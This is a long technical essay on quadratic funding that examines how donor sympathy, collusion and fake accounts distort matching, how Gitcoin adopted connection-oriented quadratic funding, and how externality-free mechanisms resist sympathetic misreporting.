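Direct giving improves as donors become more sympathetic and QF gets worse, so at some budget they cross. Suppose each of n donors has a benefit of β ln(F + 1). Direct giving brings F + 1 to β(1 + B), and QF brings it to n times that. Moving from direct giving to QF therefore

- raises each person's benefit by β ln n, or nβ ln n in total
- costs an extra (n − 1)β(1 + B)

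Direct giving is better when the extra cost is larger than the extra benefit, which happens when

1 + B > n ln n/(n − 1)

For 25 donors, the right side is 3.35, so direct giving produces higher welfare than QF once B is above about 2.35. At this crossover, funding is 5.7 under direct giving and 167 under QF, and both achieve 61 per cent of the best welfare. Miller and colleagues simulated budgets only up to 2, just below the crossover for identical donors.

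β has dropped out of the condition, so how much people value the good makes no difference. Group size does. The crossover is at a budget of 1.0 for 5 donors, 3.7 for 100, 5.9 for 1,000 and 12.8 for a million. If people have a fixed budget to divide among everyone, QF becomes the safer choice as the group grows. If they instead put a fixed weight of 0.1 on each person, their budget is 9.9 in a group of 100, and direct giving wins easily.

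The experimental estimates from the previous section fall on both sides of the crossover:

| Weight on one other person | How concern grows with the group | B | Direct giving | QF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Fixed budget | 0.10 | 26% | 99.8% |
| 0.33 | Fixed budget | 0.33 | 32% | 98% |
| 0.10 | Andreoni's rate | 0.87 | 43% | 92% |
| 0.10 | Fixed weight | 2.4 | 61% | 60% |
| 0.33 | Andreoni's rate | 2.9 | 65% | 48% |
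| 0.33 | Fixed weight | 8.0 | 87% | Below zero |

The last two columns show welfare as a share of the best possible. QF is close to ideal in the first three rows, about equal to direct giving in the fourth, and worse than direct giving in the last two. The fifth row is more plausible than the sixth.

### Who pays for the match

So far donors have ignored the cost of the match, which is reasonable if a distant foundation pays for it. But if taxes on the same 25 people fund the match, each gift also raises the donor's own tax bill.

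Buterin and colleagues worked this out for selfish donors. With n identical donors who split the tax equally, a gift of 1 raises funding by n, and taxes pay for n − 1 of those units. The donor therefore pays 1 for the gift and (n − 1)/n in extra tax, and stops giving where

n × u′(F) = 2 − 1/n

The sum of marginal benefits is now almost twice what it should be, so the good is under-provided. For the 25 donors, F falls from 49 to 24.5. Welfare is only 6 per cent below its maximum, a far smaller loss than under direct giving.

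Buterin and colleagues leave sympathy out of this calculation, and Miller and colleagues leave out taxes. Combining them reverses the effect of sympathy. Suppose donors care about other people's taxes as much as about their benefits. A gift of 1 then brings the donor n(1 + B)u′(F) in prosocial utility, and costs 1 for the gift plus (1 + B)(n − 1)/n for everyone's extra tax. Setting the two equal and dividing by 1 + B gives

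n × u′(F) = 1 + 1/(1 + B) − 1/n

As B rises from 0 to n − 1, the right side falls from 2 − 1/n to 1. Sympathy therefore raises funding towards the best level but never past it.

Donors might instead sympathise with other people's benefits but count only their own tax. The right side is then (2 − 1/n)/(1 + B). With 25 donors, it falls to 1 at a budget of B = 0.96 and keeps falling as the budget grows.

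| B | Outside money | Taxes, counting everyone's | Taxes, counting only one's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| 1 | 99 | 33.2 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 149 | 37.7 | 75.5 |
| 3 | 199 | 40.3 | 101.0 |

At B = 3, the group gets 99 per cent of the maximum possible welfare if donors take everyone's taxes into account, 89 per cent if they take only their own into account, and 45 per cent if the money comes from outside.

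#### Sympathy for the funder

Over-provision also disappears when the matching funds come from outside, if donors care about the funder. Suppose each donor puts the same weight α on the funder's money as on every other person's benefit. Each donor then maximizes 1 − α times their own benefit net of their gift, plus α times social welfare. At the gifts that selfish donors would choose under QF, each donor is already giving the amount that is best for themselves, and total funding already maximizes social welfare. No donor can improve either term by changing their gift, so those gifts remain an equilibrium.

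This argument works even if donors value the good differently and some are more sympathetic than others, as long as each donor treats everyone else equally. So QF overfunds the good because donors sympathize with the people who benefit but not with those who pay.

Most donors probably care less about a foundation's bank balance than about their friends. They may care about what the foundation would otherwise have funded, but a donor cannot easily see which other projects lose money because of their gift.

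### A smaller match when sympathy is known

A fund that knows B can correct for it by reducing the match. Buterin and colleagues proposed a suitable rule for a different purpose, to keep the cost within a funder's budget. It gives QF a weight w and direct giving a weight 1 − w:

F = w × (√c_1 + … + √c_n)² + (1 − w) × (c_1 + … + c_n)

With n identical donors, one more unit from any of them raises funding by 1 + w(n − 1). For sympathetic donors to stop at the best level, this has to equal n/(1 + B), the same figure as for a fixed match. Solving for w gives

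w = (n − 1 − B)/((1 + B)(n − 1))

For 25 donors, the right weight on QF, w, is 0.48 at B = 1, 0.31 at B = 2 and 0.22 at B = 3. It is 1 for selfish donors and 0 at B = 24, where direct giving is already efficient. In large groups with a fixed budget, w is close to 1/(1 + B). Buterin and colleagues had shown that with many selfish donors, the sum of marginal benefits under the mixed rule settles at about 1/w, which means too little funding. Sympathy divides that sum by 1 + B, which raises funding and can cancel the shortfall.

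The fund does not need to know B precisely. Suppose it sets w for a budget of 2, at 0.31:

| Actual B | Funding level | Share of best welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.7 | 85% |
| 1 | 32.3 | 98% |
| 2 | 49 | 100% |
| 3 | 65.7 | 98% |
| 5 | 99 | 90% |

Plain QF would do better only if the donors were nearly selfish, and its welfare at B = 5 would be negative.

Another possible correction is to change the power in the QF formula. For 25 donors with a budget of 2, a power of about 0.6 instead of 1/2 also brings funding to 49. But Buterin and colleagues point out that goods with many small beneficiaries lose more than goods with a few large ones when the power is above 1/2. The mixed rule treats goods with many donors more evenly.

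Both corrections assume that donors are about equally sympathetic. If one good attracts close friends and another attracts strangers, using a single w gives the first too much funding and the second too little.

### When projects compete for a limited pool

Most funds have a limited pool to divide among many projects, but the money QF requires grows with the square of the number of donors. Ten gifts of 1 require a match of 90, and a hundred gifts of 1 require 9,900.

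Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, studied two rounds of QF at Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software. In the main categories, the matches the formula required exceeded the matching pool in less than four days, though the rounds lasted more than two weeks. Gitcoin then divided every project's match by the same number k so that the total fit the pool. Pasquini shows that this is the mixed rule with w = 1/k. In practice, k was typically between 10 and 20, so the weight on QF was 0.05 to 0.1.

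With weights that low, the 25 donors with a budget of 2 would bring funding to only between 12 and 19. A small pool therefore prevents a typical good from getting too much, but the money can still go to the wrong projects because of donors' sympathy.

Miller and colleagues illustrate this with two competing projects, the first with two users and the second with a single user who has many admirers. They state that the second project ends up with the whole pool as the number of admirers grows.

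Suppose there are 22 admirers, each user's benefit is 100 ln(F + 1), and a pool of 100 is available under Gitcoin's rule. As in Pasquini's model, donors take k as given.

| | First project (two users) | Second project (one user) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 99 | 99 | 1,184 |
| Matching, no sympathy | 199 | 99 | 1,222 |
| Matching, 22 admirers | 103 | 195 | 1,159 |

The middle row is also the best outcome. The second project's only user already funds it to the efficient level, so it needs no match. The first project needs 99.5 from the pool, which is almost exactly what the pool contains.

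With the admirers, donors still give about 99 to each project in total. But the second project's donations now come from 23 people, so its match is 22 times as large as the first project's. The first project gets 4 from the pool and the second gets 96. Total funding is about right, but each project gets close to the amount the other should get. The fund spends 100 and lowers welfare by 25 compared with no matching.

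With n people in the example, the pool splits in a ratio of about 1 to n − 3, so the first project's share approaches zero as n grows, as Miller and colleagues state. Donors who used the second project directly would give the same amounts as admirers, so the formula would produce the same match.

Pasquini (2022), in *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding*, suggests a different rule for limited pools. Projects would receive money only from the pool, in proportion to their QF totals, and the fund would keep donors' gifts for a later round. The paper concludes that selfish donors would then divide the pool optimally, but the central equation in its proof requires every project's marginal benefit to exceed the average across all projects by the same positive amount, which is impossible.

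### Sympathy, collusion and fake accounts

A group of donors can also exploit QF deliberately, by agreeing to give more than each would alone. *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (Weyl, 2015) analyses this kind of collusion in a related system, where people pay the square of the number of votes they buy. A colluding group of M people buys M times as many votes as its members would separately, because each member takes into account what their votes are worth to the whole group.

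The same reasoning applies to QF. A donor in a perfectly colluding group of M gives until the next unit would no longer be worth its cost to the group, as if they put a sympathy weight of 1 on each of the other M − 1 members. Fake accounts have the same effect. Miller and colleagues suggest treating a fake account as a person with strong sympathy for its creator, and splitting a gift among M accounts does make the creator count as M people who each value the good as much as the creator does.

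In the 25-donor example, all of these bring funding to 89:

- 25 donors who each have a prosocial budget of 0.8
- 5 donors who collude perfectly and 20 who are selfish
- 25 selfish donors, one of whom also has 20 fake accounts

Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023) conclude in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding* that natural and planned coordination do not differ mathematically. If all 25 donors colluded perfectly, they would give just under 50 in total, and the fund would have to add about 1,199.

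#### Where they differ

Sympathy is more stable than collusion because a sympathetic donor already prefers to give the larger amount, while every cartel member has an incentive to secretly give nothing. Buterin and colleagues imagine a cartel of 100 people who each give $1,000 to their own project under the mixed rule with w = 0.1. The quadratic part of the rule pays out $1 million, so each member gets back $10,000, for a profit of $9,000. A member who secretly gives nothing still gets back $9,801, which is $801 more profit.

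Identity checks can stop fake accounts, and Buterin and colleagues recommend auditing small groups that receive large matches, but neither measure would change what friends honestly want to give one another.

A smaller match protects less against fraud than it may seem to. Buterin and colleagues calculate that someone needs more than 1/w accounts to profit, which is 10 accounts at w = 0.1. This counts only the quadratic part of the rule. The direct part returns most of the donor's own money, so a donor can profit with just two accounts if the project pays its funding back to them. If each account gives $100, the project receives $40 from the quadratic part and $180 from the direct part, which is $20 more than the donor gave.

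A platform cannot easily tell collusion from goodwill, because teams that like each other's work would leave the same record of contributions as teams that collude. In the Gitcoin rounds, at least 20 per cent of the contributions that project teams made to other projects were reciprocal, meaning that the other team also gave to theirs. Pasquini (2020) calculates that with k = 20, a ring of 25 such contributors makes money if about 60 per cent of them keep the bargain.

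#### Discounting pairs of donors

Vitalik Buterin's post *Pairwise coordination subsidies* treats fake accounts and relatives who care about each other as the same problem. The proposed remedy relies on the fact that a QF match is a sum over pairs of donors. Each pair that gives to the same project adds 2√(c_i c_j). Buterin multiplies this by a coefficient between 0 and 1 that falls as the two people's gifts overlap more:

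M/(M + T)

T is the sum of √(c_i c_j) over all the projects in the round, and the fund chooses M. Under plain QF, two people who each put $1 million into a fake project would collect a match of $2 million. With the discount, they can't collect more than 2M, however much they put in.

Buterin reasons that a fully coordinated pair should get no match, because its members can already take each other's gains into account. The mixed rule leads to the same conclusion. For identical donors with a weight of α on each other person, the formula for w simplifies to (1 − α)/(1 + B), which is zero when α = 1. With partial sympathy, the right match is smaller than 1 − α, because each donor also cares about people outside the pair.

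Overlapping gifts are poor evidence of sympathy, which weakens this approach. A reader commenting on the post objects that strangers who all care about climate change would look coordinated and lose part of their match. Buterin concedes that the scheme disadvantages people with genuinely strong preferences, but replies that close-knit groups have other ways to cooperate and need the subsidy less. Connection-oriented quadratic funding uses donors' membership in social groups as evidence of sympathy.

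## Connection-oriented quadratic funding and its use at Gitcoin

Before Gitcoin used connection-oriented quadratic funding (CO-QF), it tried another way to correct for donors who already cooperate. According to *A Proposal to Improve Pairwise Coordination Subsidies*, the platform's early rounds used pairwise-bounded matching, Buterin's discount on pairs of donors.

Suppose four donors each give 1 to the same project and nothing to any other. QF adds 2 for each of the six pairs, or 12 in all. With Buterin's parameter M set at 1, each pair's coefficient is 1/2, so the match is 6. If all four give 100 instead, QF adds 1,200, while the discounted match rises only to 11.9. *Pairwise coordination subsidies* shows that k coordinated donors can collect at most k(k − 1)M in matching funds, which is 12 here.

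However, the limit grows quickly with the number of accounts, reaching 56 for eight accounts and 9,900 for a hundred. Buterin suggests a lower M for accounts with weaker proof of identity. A reader points out that two conspirators could also get around the discount by each persuading innocent people to support a different fake project, and never both giving to the same project. Buterin agrees, and doubts that any funding rule could distinguish a real public good from a fake one that has convinced the same number of people.

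### From pairs to groups

In December 2022, Joel Miller, Glen Weyl and Leon Erichsen published a paper on rules that use information about donors' social groups. They started from a gap in QF, which imposes diminishing returns on individuals but not on groups. If one of the four donors raises their gift from 1 to 100, the match rises from 12 to only 66. If all four do so together, the match rises a hundredfold, to 1,200.

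In a blog post about the paper, Miller and colleagues explain that three earlier proposals did not solve this. Pairwise discounting failed their definition of collusion resistance, and so did Cluster Match, which pools each group's gifts and applies QF to the pools. Under Offset Match, a donor's gift could fail to increase the project's funding. Their own proposal, Connection-Oriented Cluster Match (COCM), met the definition. Gitcoin still uses that name and its abbreviation for the later version that the 2025 paper calls CO-QF.

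### How the algorithm works

For each project, CO-QF uses the gifts, a list of social groups, and each person's weight in each group. Each person's weights add up to 1, so someone who belongs equally to two groups has a weight of 0.5 in each. Miller and colleagues suggest that a firm could use its departments as groups, and a city could use its neighbourhoods or tax brackets.

The match starts at zero. The algorithm then takes every pair of groups, g and h, and does the following:

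1. It leaves out everyone who belongs to both groups.
2. It multiplies each remaining g member's gift by that person's weight in g, and adds up the results.
3. It does the same for the remaining members of h.
4. It multiplies the two totals, takes the square root, and adds the result to the match.

It goes through each pair twice, once as (g, h) and once as (h, g), so each pair of groups adds

2 × √(weighted gifts from g only × weighted gifts from h only)

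If one side gives nothing, the product is zero, and this pair adds nothing to the match, however much the other side gives.

The result for the four donors who give 1 each depends on how they are connected:

| Groups | Match | Total funding |
|---|---|---|
| Each donor in a group of their own | 12 | 16 |
| Two separate pairs | 4 | 8 |
| All four in one group | 0 | 4 |

The top row is the same as under ordinary QF. In the middle row, each pair gives 2, so the algorithm takes the square root of 2 × 2, which is 2, and counts it twice. In the bottom row, there is no other group to agree with.

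Groups can also overlap. Suppose Ann and Ben form one group, and Ben, Cara and Dan form another. The algorithm leaves out Ben, who is in both groups, and calculates the match from Ann's gift of 1 and the combined gift of 2 from Cara and Dan. The match is 2√2, or about 2.83, and total funding is 6.83, including Ben's unmatched gift.

When groups do not overlap, the total simplifies. If C_g is everything that group g gives, and there are k groups, then

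F = (√C_1 + √C_2 + … + √C_k)²

This is the QF formula with groups in place of individuals. A hundred members of a group who give 1 each count the same as one member who gives 100.

The rule uses shared group membership as a rough sign of sympathy, in place of sympathy weights, which no fund could observe. Miller and colleagues take this idea from the sociologist Georg Simmel, who described a person's identity as the combination of groups they belong to. Friends already give partly on each other's behalf, so the fund pays nothing for their agreement and spends its money on agreement between people with fewer ties.

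### Why Gitcoin dropped the first version

The first version of CO-QF had a stronger penalty. When it compared g with h, it took an additional square root of a g member's gift (so a gift of 100 counted as 10) if that person also belonged to h or shared any group with someone in h.

This guaranteed that if every member of a listed group gave x, the match would grow no faster than the square root of x. With large gifts, a group that gave a hundred times as much would increase the match at most about tenfold, the same limit that QF places on a single donor.

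At Gitcoin, though, groups overlapped so much that almost everyone shared a group with someone on the other side. The algorithm therefore took the additional square root of nearly every gift, and projects received very similar matches. Miller and colleagues did not formally interview anyone about this version, but in casual conversations, Gitcoin staff, round managers and project teams worried that good projects did not stand out in the results. The managers of a climate round had a similar complaint. According to a retrospective published by Gitcoin, the method flattened results when they tested it on two earlier rounds, and they combined it with QF.

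The second version removed the additional square root and lost the guarantee. Suppose two friends share one group, and each belongs equally to that group and to one other that the other friend is not in. If each gives x to a project, QF adds 2x and CO-QF adds x. CO-QF halves the match, but the match still grows in proportion to their gifts.

### Guessing groups from donations

Gitcoin had no list of its donors' social groups, so it first looked at public records on the Ethereum blockchain of who had attended certain events or joined certain organisations. Only about 20 per cent of donors had any such records.

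It then tried grouping donors together only if they had supported exactly the same set of projects. This was easy to exploit, because people who all wanted to fund one project could give it most of their money and each add small gifts to a different selection of other projects. The algorithm would then put each of them in a separate group, and their project would receive the full QF match.

The solution Gitcoin settled on treats each project as a group. Everyone who gives to a project belongs to its group, with a weight equal to the share of their total donations that went there. Suppose two people each give 10 to project P, and nobody else supports it. QF would add 20. Under CO-QF, the match for P depends on what else they fund:

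| Other gifts | Match for P |
|---|---|
| One gives 10 to A, the other 10 to B | 10 |
| One gives 1 to A, the other 1 to B | 1.8 |
| Both give 10 to A | 0 |
| Both give 10 to A and 10 to B | 0 |
| Neither gives to anything else | 0 |

The second row shows how the weights discourage token gifts. The result in the last row makes the rule effective against the crudest fraud. Gitcoin's *Leveling the Field* (2024) describes a project, Crypto Babes Club, that received 207 donations of similar size from accounts that opened at about the same time and supported nothing else. If the gifts were equal, QF would add 206 for every 1 given, and CO-QF would add nothing.

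Honest donors can also lose their match. The algorithm treats two strangers who study every project and independently choose the same ones as a single social circle. A donor who gives only to the one project they love earns it no match.

### What the simulations tested

Miller and colleagues compared CO-QF with QF and direct giving in a simulation. The simulation had one public good, an unlimited matching fund, and the 25 donors in five groups described earlier. Donor i's personal benefit was β_i ln(F + 1). The researchers drew each β_i from a normal distribution cut off at 0 and 1, with a mean of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 depending on the donor's group.

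They varied the spread of valuations around those means and set the prosocial budget B at 0.1, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. They also varied z, the share of that budget reserved for a donor's own group, from 1/6 (equal sympathy for everyone else) to 1. For each combination they ran 50 trials, calculated the equilibrium gifts under all three rules, and divided the resulting welfare by the highest possible welfare.

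They report that CO-QF can do better than both other rules across the whole range of budgets and does at least as well as QF even in the setting QF was designed for. Neither z nor the spread of valuations made much difference.

The result for nearly selfish donors does not follow from the published formula. All the members of a group face the same match, because their gifts go into the same total. As under direct giving, only the member with the highest weighted valuation has a reason to give. With logarithmic benefits, F + 1 in equilibrium is therefore

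- the highest weighted valuation among all donors, under direct giving
- the sum of the highest weighted valuation in each group, under CO-QF
- the sum of all weighted valuations, under QF

For the usual 25 identical donors, split into five groups, these levels are 2(1 + B), 10(1 + B) and 50(1 + B), while the best level is 50.

| B | CO-QF funding | Direct giving, share of best welfare | CO-QF, share of best welfare | QF, share of best welfare |
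|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 23% | 72% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 14 | 36% | 83% | 97% |
| 1 | 19 | 45% | 89% | 90% |
| 2 | 29 | 58% | 96% | 69% |
| 4 | 49 | 72% | 100% | 18% |
| 8 | 89 | 87% | 93% | Below zero |

For selfish donors, QF is exactly efficient, while CO-QF is less efficient because its match is too small. CO-QF becomes more efficient than QF at a budget of about 1. In the simulated setting, this threshold is also about 1 if the members of each group value the good equally, and about 0.8 if their valuations vary as widely as the set-up allows. QF should therefore have been more efficient at budgets of 0.1 and 0.5, and CO-QF at 1.5 and 2.

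Miller and colleagues solved a system of equations numerically to find the equilibria. If their code required every donor's stopping condition to hold exactly, the equations would have no solution when members of a group value the good differently, which may explain the mismatch.

The table still supports CO-QF for a fund that does not know how sympathetic its donors are. CO-QF never falls below 72 per cent of the best welfare, whereas QF and direct giving both do very badly at one end of the range. It is exactly right at B = 4, the value donors would have if they valued the four other members of their group as much as themselves and cared about nobody else. Each group would then behave like a single donor, which is how the formula treats it.

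The finding that z hardly matters follows partly from the simulation's set-up. Everyone receives the same total sympathy whatever z is, so funding under QF does not change with z. The simulation has no one like the user with 22 admirers in the earlier example.

#### What one good leaves out

With a single good and identical donors, CO-QF works only by lowering the match. Five groups of equal size reduce QF's 24-for-1 match to 4-for-1, a rate that a fund could offer without knowing anything about groups. Gitcoin's limited pools had already brought matches below the full QF amount. The platform needed a better way to divide the pool between projects, which can only be tested with at least two projects.

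CO-QF could help in the example with the 22 admirers, where QF gave almost the whole pool to the project with one user. If the people running the fund know that the admirers and their friend form one group, and that the other project's two users belong to separate groups, CO-QF gives the whole pool to that other project, which is the best outcome. But if the admirers do not know one another and share no group, CO-QF treats them as broad support and misallocates the pool as QF did.

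The simulated groups were also the same size, did not overlap, and were known to the fund in advance. Gitcoin's algorithm derives its groups from the same donations it matches, and these groups overlap heavily. If the two users gave only to their own project and the admirers only to theirs, neither project would receive a match under Gitcoin's method.

### Adoption at Gitcoin

A typical Gitcoin round has a list of vetted projects and a pool of $50,000 to $200,000 from foundations, companies and other large donors. Most rounds cap how much of the pool one project can receive.

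Gitcoin introduced CO-QF in late 2023 and let round managers choose between it, QF, and a weighted average of the two. Miller and colleagues count 38 later rounds, which distributed about $4.5 million. Of these, 32 (84 per cent) used CO-QF or a blend to set the match, and they distributed about $4 million (89 per cent of the money). The paper's introduction instead gives 89 per cent as the share of rounds.

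Other sources give different totals. *A Case Study in Plural Governance Design*, a 2024 workshop paper by Miller, Kanich and Weyl, puts the amount at $2.9 million, but Gitcoin had already claimed more than $5.5 million in October of that year. Gitcoin also claimed that CO-QF improved allocations by about 50 per cent, but did not explain how it measured this.

Miller and colleagues treat the adoption figures as evidence that CO-QF met round managers' needs. The managers had a choice, but Gitcoin ran some of the rounds itself, and its data lead, Umar Khan, said the company had moved almost all of its rounds to CO-QF within six months. The figures therefore partly reflect Gitcoin's preference. One of the paper's three authors also worked part-time for Gitcoin during the design of the second version and parts of the research.

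### What round managers thought

To hear from people with less of a stake in the result, Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteer round managers who did not work for Gitcoin and had not advised on the design. The interviews lasted 15 minutes to an hour and asked open questions about what each person liked and disliked about both rules.

Six of the eight managers complained that QF rewarded popularity. They said donors had no time to read every application, so they supported names they recognised, and a team could raise its match more easily by advertising than by improving its work. Three of the six called this unfair. One of the six added that donors eventually stop supporting heavily promoted projects that deliver nothing. Another manager had no complaints about QF and valued it for making people feel heard.

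All eight managers thought CO-QF divided money better. Five said it showed more clearly which projects would benefit the whole community, and three called its results fairer. One had started telling project teams not to bother gaming the system.

The most serious objection concerned how Gitcoin inferred groups. One manager had seen donors follow projects over several rounds, independently reach the same conclusions about which ones delivered, and lose matching money because their choices coincided. The earlier table shows this case as the zero for identical choices. This flaw is troubling in a rule meant to reveal what a community wants, because the donors who pay most attention may also be the most likely to agree.

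Half of the managers also worried that CO-QF gave people less reason to take part. Under QF, a donor could hope that $1 would bring a project $100 from the pool, and teams campaigned hard for every extra supporter. Under CO-QF, a gift might bring nothing from the pool. This mattered a great deal to some managers because they saw the rounds mainly as a way to build community and start collaborations. Two others expected the opposite, since donors now had a reason to support several projects and teams had a reason to look beyond their own.

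These interviews are good evidence of which problems managers noticed, but weaker evidence that CO-QF raised welfare. None of the eight managers could observe how much people benefited from each project, and they were speaking to the researchers who had designed the rule. Gitcoin was more cautious in its advice than the managers were in the interviews. It warned that CO-QF may disadvantage new projects, recommended against it for close-knit communities, and acknowledged in its slides, *COCM* (2024), that people could still exploit it.

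#### How donors responded

GainForest.Earth's *Metafunding*, a proposal for research funding that lists Miller among its experts, analyses 5.2 million donations from 23 Gitcoin rounds. The number of donors who supported only one project was the highest in Gitcoin's history in GG22 and GG23, two recent rounds that used CO-QF, even though these donors' gifts earned no match.

GainForest.Earth concludes that either Gitcoin had failed to explain the rule or something else was wrong. The finding also casts doubt on the equilibrium models, which assume that donors know the formula and adjust their gifts to it. People who give to one project regardless of the match may be helping friends, enjoying giving, or unaware of how the formula works. CO-QF can still keep such gifts from drawing on the matching pool, but it is not changing how these donors give.

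### Gitcoin and CO-QF in 2026

According to Mathildadv.eth, in *Gitcoin DAO 2026 Budget Request*, Gitcoin dissolved Grants Lab, the unit that had run its grants business, in mid-2025 and continued with a small team. CO-QF outlasted the unit, but quadratic funding was now one of several methods Gitcoin used, including one based on prediction markets, in its next round, GG24, in October 2025. Gitcoin divided the work for that round into six fields.

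Giveth, another donation platform, ran two GG24 rounds with pools of $200,000 and $100,000. Luz's *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective* counts 64 projects and 1,286 donors. *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025) explains that the organisers calculated the matches with CO-QF alone, after excluding gifts of $1 or less and donors who failed an identity check.

In the larger round, ten projects reached the $10,000 cap, together taking half the pool. One of them had 604 donors and another had 29. The cap hides how much their matches would otherwise have differed, but under plain QF a project with 29 small donors would have been unlikely to receive as much as one with 604.

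Recon, a software team, complained about its match, which ranked 28th even though the team ranked fifth by money raised and 13th by number of donors. The organisers replied that only nine of its donations, worth about $150, had passed the eligibility checks, and that four of those came from people who had donated to no other project. So the checks caused most of the shortfall, and CO-QF reduced the match further.

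Giveth has also used CO-QF outside Gitcoin's programme, including in a round described in *ENS x Octant Public Goods Round Results & Wrap-up* (2025). Quadratic funding in general can still attract large sums. A round that Giveth completed in May 2026 had a matching pool of 637 ETH (EtherWorld, *Ethereum Security QF Round Closes With Record 637 ETH Matching Pool*, 2026).

Gitcoin is moving away from this work. In the summer of 2026, its leaders planned to spend about $1.2 million over six months on products that help people organise local activities, and to review progress in December, according to *Transition Stewards Meetings*. In a discussion of *Trust graphs and transitionary stewards* (2026), Gitcoin's founder, Kevin Owocki, blamed past troubles on spending about $25 million to build a product that almost nobody wanted. The organisation still held a separate matching pool of about $10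 million for public goods. It had not decided whether the Gitcoin name would continue, pass to another organisation or disappear.

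## Mechanisms that work whatever donors' sympathies are

CO-QF treats shared group membership as a sign of sympathy, and it misallocates money when that sign is wrong. A designer could instead look for rules under which sympathy doesn't change what people do. Most of the theory concerns mechanisms in which people report what a project is worth to them, and a formula turns the reports into a decision and payments.

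### How sympathy rewards a false report

The pivotal mechanism, which Edward Clarke proposed in 1971, gives selfish people no reason to lie. Each person reports their net value for a project, meaning their benefit minus their share of the cost. The project goes ahead if the reports add up to more than zero. Anyone whose report changes the decision pays a tax equal to the net loss that the change causes everyone else.

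Suppose three people have net values of +30, +10 and −25. The total is +15, so the project goes ahead. Without the first person's report, the total would be −15 and the project would stop, so the first person pays a tax of 15. The other two pay nothing, because removing either person's report would not change the decision.

If the second person reports 25 instead of 10, the second and third reports add up to zero, so the first person's report causes no net loss and the first person no longer pays the tax of 15. The second person still pays nothing. A selfish second person is indifferent between the truth and this lie, but one with even slight sympathy for the first prefers the lie. Nobody else in the group loses from the lie, because the tax revenue has to leave the group. If members received it, they would have a reason to push up one another's taxes.

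The decision is still correct in this case, but it can be wrong in others. If the third person's net value were −45, the project would lose 5 overall and should not go ahead. The second person could make it go ahead by reporting 46. They would pay a tax of 15 for a project worth 10 to them, while the first person would gain 30 and pay no tax. The second person would prefer this outcome if they put a weight above 1/6 on the first person's payoff and none on the third's.

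The pivotal mechanism belongs to a family of mechanisms in which a selfish person does best by reporting truthfully, whatever others report. Daske (2018), in *Externality Assessments, Welfare Judgments, and Mechanism Design*, notes that mechanisms typically cannot achieve this property once people care about each other's payoffs, even if everyone knows how much they care.

### Removing people's influence on one another

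The lie works because the second person's report changes the first person's tax. In *Robust Mechanism Design and Social Preferences*, Bierbrauer, Ockenfels and colleagues (2016) rule out such influence with "externality-free" mechanisms, in which nobody's report can change the payoff of another person who reports truthfully.

The argument assumes only one thing about motives, that people choose the option that pays them most when their choice affects nobody else. Altruists, people who dislike inequality and people who return kindness for kindness all satisfy this assumption. If a mechanism is externality-free and truthful reporting is best for a selfish person, then truthful reporting is also a best response for all of these people when everyone else reports truthfully. The designer therefore does not need to know anyone's sympathy weights.

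Bierbrauer and colleagues tested the idea with students in Cologne, using a trade between a buyer and a seller. The buyer's value for the good could be high or low, as could the seller's cost. They compared the mechanism that earns the seller most when everyone is selfish with the best externality-free one. These are the payoffs when a high-value buyer faces a low-cost seller:

| Mechanism | Buyer's report | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff |
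|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for selfish people | True | 3.99 | 6.65 |
| Designed for selfish people | Too low | 3.97 | 5.52 |
| Externality-free | True | 3.43 | 5.33 |
| Externality-free | Too low | 3.41 | 5.33 |

Under the first mechanism, a buyer can give up 0.02 to take 1.13 from a seller who is earning more. A buyer who does this acts out of resentment of inequality or of the seller's behaviour, not sympathy, but exploits the same weakness. Of 63 high-value buyers, 8 understated their value to a low-cost seller and 10 to a high-cost one. Under the externality-free mechanism, the corresponding numbers were 1 and 2 of 64.

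If everyone told the truth, the seller would earn an average of 4.77 under the externality-free mechanism, which encourages honesty, and 4.91 under the first mechanism. The first mechanism would do worse only if more than 38 per cent of buyers understated their value, and about 14 per cent did. The seller's actual average was 4.82, slightly but not statistically significantly above 4.77.

Almost all the lies had come from buyers, so the researchers then designed a third mechanism that removed only the buyer's influence on the seller. It earned the seller 4.90, significantly more than either of the other two. It would have cost nothing even with selfish buyers, because payments had to balance only on average and the seller's receipts could be adjusted. But a designer can use this approach only after seeing which lies people tell.

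In a second application, to income tax, full protection increased total utility. One of two people is highly skilled and the other is not. A scheme by Thomas Piketty achieves the highest total utility among selfish people by making each person's tax depend on what the other reports. By lying, a highly skilled person loses 0.02 and cuts the other's utility from 3.98 to 2.32, and 21 of 126 did so. An ordinary income tax, which depends only on a person's own income, is externality-free. It produced an average total utility of 6.93, against 6.78 under Piketty's scheme. About the same share of people lied as in the trading experiment, but here it was enough for 5 per cent to lie for the externality-free mechanism to do better.

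### What a balanced budget allows

Externality-freeness is hard to achieve with a public good because any report that changes the funding level changes what everyone gets, so payments have to cancel that effect. The expected externality mechanism, published in 1979 by Kenneth Arrow and by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, cancels it on average.

Suppose Ivy and Jack are deciding whether to build a shared path. The path's net value to each of them is +6 or −2, with equal chances, and each knows only their own value. They build the path unless both report −2, and anyone who reports +6 pays the other 1.

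The payment equals the average harm that a report of +6 does to the other person. If Ivy reports +6, they build the path whatever Jack says. If she reports −2, they build it only if he wants it. Reporting +6 instead of −2 therefore changes the outcome only when Jack's value is −2, which is half the time, and he then loses 2.

| Ivy's report | Jack's average value from the path | Payment from Ivy | Total for Jack |
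|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Ivy's report cannot change what Jack gets on average, so neither sympathy nor spite gives her a reason to lie. Self-interest doesn't either, because she gets more by being honest. If her true value is +6, she gets 5 by reporting it and would get 3 by denying it. If her true value is −2, she gets −1 by reporting it and would get −3 by lying. These figures leave out what Jack pays her, which her report cannot affect. The budget balances because the money only moves between the two of them.

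This protection is weaker than the protection in the Cologne experiments. It requires everyone to agree on the probabilities, and if Ivy learned Jack's value, her report could again help or harm him.

Daske proves that, under certain conditions, two people with a balanced budget can do nothing else. Their values and their sympathy weights are both private. The theorem covers decision rules that

- are Pareto efficient by people's prosocial utilities
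- respond to changes in what people value
- affect the two people in similar ways when the other's value or sympathy changes

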